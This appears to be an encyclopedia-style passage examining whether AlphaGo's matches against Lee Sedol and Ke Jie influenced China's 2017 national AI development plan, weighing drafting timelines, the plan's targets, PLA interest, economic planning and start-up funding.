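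A former Google China executive told Fox Business that even with official permission, Google would have to win over users, who had turned to Chinese services since it left. Chen Chao, a 30-year-old project manager who had once used Gmail and Google search, left the Wuzhen event impressed by the company's technology. But he said he would probably not go back to its products even if they became available.

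## Did the match change Chinese AI policy?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, 54 days after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. The Wuzhen match cannot have prompted the plan, because the leadership had decided to write one in the summer of 2016. Many writers have since described the plan as a response to AlphaGo. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 came early enough to influence the leadership's decision, and there is some evidence that it did.

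### The "Sputnik moment"

In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee argues that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik Moment" for AI. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the alarmed United States responded by creating NASA and heavily subsidizing mathematics and science teaching. Lee writes that the 2016 match plunged China into an AI fever "overnight", although the excitement did not quite equal the American reaction to Sputnik.

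Lee then points out that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke's last defeat. His account suggests a connection, though he does not say outright that the defeat caused the plan. The Asia Society was more direct in its introduction to an excerpt from Lee's book, calling the match "the incident that catalyzed Beijing's feverish rush" to catch up with American AI.

The Sputnik comparison is older than the book. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) used it three days after the plan came out, and an August article by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, suggested that AlphaGo might have been a second Sputnik. Axios, CNAS and Quartz all relied on a New York Times report, which got the claim from two unnamed professors who advised the Chinese government on AI, so the claim is less well supported than it looks.

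### What the plan set out

The plan has goals for three dates, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives along with targets for the size of the industry:

| Year | Main goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
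| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The first industry target required the fastest growth. Jeffrey Ding calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that it meant a tenfold expansion in three years, based on a research firm's estimate of the core industry's size in 2017. The industry would have to more than double every year until 2020, then grow by 20 to 22 per cent a year to meet the later targets.

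The plan also discusses risks, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations. It calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI. By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and ways to assess and control the security of AI systems. The government also wanted to use AI to control society. According to the plan, AI can detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, and will be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability.

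The opening part of the plan cites international competition, slower economic growth, an ageing population and pressure on the environment as reasons China needed it, but does not mention Go.

### When the drafting began

The most detailed official account comes from a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan was published. Li Meng, the vice-minister of science and technology, said that Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies had proposed a major AI programme in July 2016 (State Council Information Office, 2017). The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided to write a plan. The science ministry, the state planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted it with the help of several hundred experts. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, approved the text.

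Li did not mention AlphaGo, even when a Financial Times reporter asked what Google and similar companies could contribute to AI in China. He answered that the drafters had studied the big foreign companies and had learned most from how much they valued talent. His silence is weak evidence that AlphaGo played no part, because a government that had just banned live coverage of the match had little reason to credit Google's program with inspiring its policy.

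The dates are more useful:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| May 2016 | Four government agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | Academicians propose a national AI programme, and the leadership decides to write a plan |
| 1 September 2016 | The Academy of Engineering sets up an expert group to draft a strategy to 2030 |
| February 2017 | The government adds "AI 2.0" to its list of science megaprojects |
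| March 2017 | The premier's annual work report mentions AI for the first time |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie plays AlphaGo in Wuzhen |
| 29 June 2017 | The science minister says the national plan has been drafted |
| 8 July 2017 | Date on the finished plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan |

The experts settled much of the plan's technical content early. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) lists the five fields the group discussed at its first meeting on 1 September: AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. All five, chosen almost nine months before the Wuzhen match, reappear among the published plan's goals for 2020.

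The government had also discussed the plan publicly well before Ke played. In March 2017, the science minister, Wan Gang, said that officials were drafting it and setting up a special fund, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). On the day of Ke's last game, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in The New York Times that China was "readying a new multibillion-dollar initiative" for AI. Their sources were two professors who had advised the government on it, possibly the same two the newspaper cited in July.

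The plan is dated 42 days after the last game, but the drafters had less time than that. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* paraphrased Wan as saying on 29 June that the plan "has already been drafted". The drafters could still have changed some wording in June, or the match could have made the leadership more eager to approve the text. But there is no sign that the match sped up the plan. In March Wan had expected to release it soon after that month's session of parliament, and it came out four months later.

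### The influence of the 2016 match

The two professors in The New York Times had worked on the plan, so they were better placed than most to know what had influenced it. According to Ding, they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider China's AI strategy. An immediate change of strategy fits 2016 much better than 2017, when the plan was almost finished. Ding describes the match against Lee Sedol as "one turning point" in China's view of AI, and a later report from Harvard's Belfer Center also dates the Sputnik moment to that match.

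Scientists used Lee Sedol's defeat to argue for a national programme. Within weeks, Deng Zhidong (2016), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a proposal that opened with AlphaGo's victory. He asked for a single national design for AI research and industry. He also wanted Chinese versions of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the first atomic bomb. He modelled the effort on the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

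But AlphaGo was only one of Deng's examples. He also cited a standard image recognition test, on which the best program's error rate had fallen from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to 3.08 per cent in February 2016, below the human rate of 5.1 per cent. A specialist who followed these results already had good reasons to want a national strategy.

Some of the planning also began before the match. On the day Lee lost the first game, Pan Yunhe of the Academy of Engineering told Science and Technology Daily (2016) that the academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" programme. The newspaper also reported that the draft of China's new five-year plan, then before parliament, treated AI as a new source of economic growth. The academy is very unlikely to have conceived AI 2.0 in the few hours after the game, and the draft five-year plan was even older.

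The three-year plan of May 2016 has a similar history. It came out two months after Lee's defeat, but the government wrote it to carry out "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for bringing the internet into traditional industries. The plan's projects included smart homes, driverless cars, wearable devices and robots, according to Georgetown University's CSET translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The match may have sped up the plan, but its subject matter came from the earlier policy.

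AI did not immediately become a top priority after Lee's defeat either. In July 2016 the government announced 15 science megaprojects, which receive large amounts of state money, and none was devoted to AI. Ding records that the government added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth seven months later. This timing fits a gradual effect better than an immediate shock. In that account, the academicians had wanted a programme for some time, and AlphaGo helped them get the government's attention.

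That is probably the most the evidence supports. The professors' account and the order of events both point to some influence, but no document explains why the leadership accepted the proposal in July 2016. Foreign governments' plans may also have mattered, since Ding found evidence that China used American AI strategy as a reference point for its own.

### The Chinese military and AlphaGo

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also became interested in AlphaGo because of the match against Lee Sedol. Elsa Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) says the program's victory "appears to have captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels" and led to high-level seminars on the subject. Learning from a board game was unusual for the PLA, which had traditionally drawn its lessons from other countries' wars.

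PLA strategists thought AlphaGo's skill at complex tactics showed how AI might help commanders make decisions. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting would move too fast for people to follow and keeping them involved in every decision would become a disadvantage. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to bring about a profound military revolution.

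Go is a poor model of war in one important respect, because both players can see the whole board. Even so, the plan published six weeks after Kania's article called for AI to support command decisions and the simulation of military operations, as Kania noted in her part of a joint commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). The PLA's strategists had seen the same uses in AlphaGo. But these are obvious military uses of AI, and the American armed forces were pursuing AI too, so the overlap does not show that the plan included them because of the game.

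### Planning and economic need

Several specialists explain the plan mainly by how China is governed. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, wrote in the joint commentary that the plan was "not a moonshot". Unlike the American Moon programme, which had one clear goal, the plan reads like a long wish list, with some passages included only to keep different parts of the bureaucracy happy.

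Creemers sees China's AI policy as a product of Chinese development planning. The leadership identifies a central problem, which at the time was the gap between people's material needs and the economy's productivity. Officials break it down into smaller problems and assign policies to each. Science and technology have been part of the answer since Deng Xiaoping's time. On this view, AI was the latest tool for old tasks such as containing the cost of health care in an ageing country and improving transport in its biggest cities.

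The history of Chinese policy supports him. Yujia He's *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (2017) traces significant state support for AI back to February 2006, when a 15-year science plan prioritized smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality. A plan for smart manufacturing followed in 2012.

In another part of the joint commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster noted that the science ministry had a more immediate interest in the plan because it was losing influence. The plan linked AI to nearly all of the state's other science programmes and created a new office inside the ministry. An ambitious AI plan would keep the ministry relevant whether or not AlphaGo had won.

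Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, put more weight on the economy. They trace the plan to a wider strategy to find new sources of growth and move Chinese industry into more advanced products. Ding agrees that economic benefit was the main force behind China's development of AI.

These explanations account well for the plan's contents and form, but less well for its timing. China had been looking for new sources of growth for years, and its planners could have written a separate AI strategy in 2014 or 2015, but they began in the summer of 2016. Possible reasons for the date include the match against Lee Sedol, rapid progress in deep learning, and lobbying by Chinese companies. According to Deng, the heads of Baidu (China's largest search company) and iFlytek (a speech-recognition company) were already calling for a national AI strategy in March 2016.

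### Start-up funding

Investment in Chinese AI companies rose sharply in the year of the Wuzhen match. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups received 11 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent. If funding elsewhere had stayed level, Chinese funding would have grown to about seven and a half times its 2016 level.

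Kai-Fu Lee also gives the 48 per cent figure and presents it as investors' response to the government's call. But the figure covers all of 2017, and more than half the year had passed when the plan came out. Investors may have acted in anticipation, since Wan had announced the plan in March. They also had other reasons to invest.

A yearly total cannot separate the effect of a match in late May from the effect of everything else that year. The 2017 figure includes almost five months of deals from before Wuzhen, and investors often negotiate for months before a deal becomes public. A few very large deals can also change a country's share, as can a rise or fall in American funding. The 2016 figure also covers time before and after a match. More than nine months of that year came after Lee Sedol's defeat, yet the Chinese share was only 11 per cent. This does not look like a sudden surge, though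 it is hard to tell how much had changed without the share for 2015.

The state had also built much of the system for this investment before AlphaGo was known in China. It set up its first venture-capital funds in 2005, and from 2013 to 2018 it created an average of 238 new ones a year. Singer and Sheehan argue that the plan's contribution was to direct this existing system towards AI. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that the Chinese technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

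### Public attention

The effect on public attention is easier to see, and it also began in 2016. Deng wrote after Lee Sedol's defeat that public attention to AI was unprecedented. At the annual political meetings in Beijing, Science and Technology Daily asked scientists and business people about the first game. One professor who played Go said the result was "a bit scary". Yi Jianqiang, an AI researcher, predicted that the match would spur the field and draw more people into it. Lin Huimin, who ran a national computer science laboratory, thought the press was exaggerating. He said that because Go has fixed rules, a strong enough computer was always going to win.

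Some researchers also saw the defeat as a missed opportunity. Wang Feiyue (2016), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had wanted a Chinese program to be the first to beat people at Go, and in 2015 he had helped plan a human-machine contest in Silicon Valley, but the plan fell through. He maintained that AlphaGo had shown the power of existing methods but had contributed no new AI technology.

By March 2017, before Ke played in Wuzhen, AlphaGo's fame was already a standard argument for government action. *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (Liu, 2017) reported that Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi and a member of China's parliament, called for a national AI strategy that month and said that AlphaGo's success "had drawn the attention of the general public". When Ke did play, the ban on live coverage made a national sensation much less likely than in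 2016.

None of these people measured public attention, and several of them wanted the government to spend more on AI. The Sputnik comparison has also been useful to investors. Bingchun Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, studied Chinese discussion of AI through policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She argues that international capital and the Chinese state have come to talk about AI in similar terms, although practice varies with policy, the economics of the technology and the people involved. Kai-Fu Lee's book is a good example of this shared language. Lee, a venture capitalist, described the government, companies and investors all putting money into AI at once.
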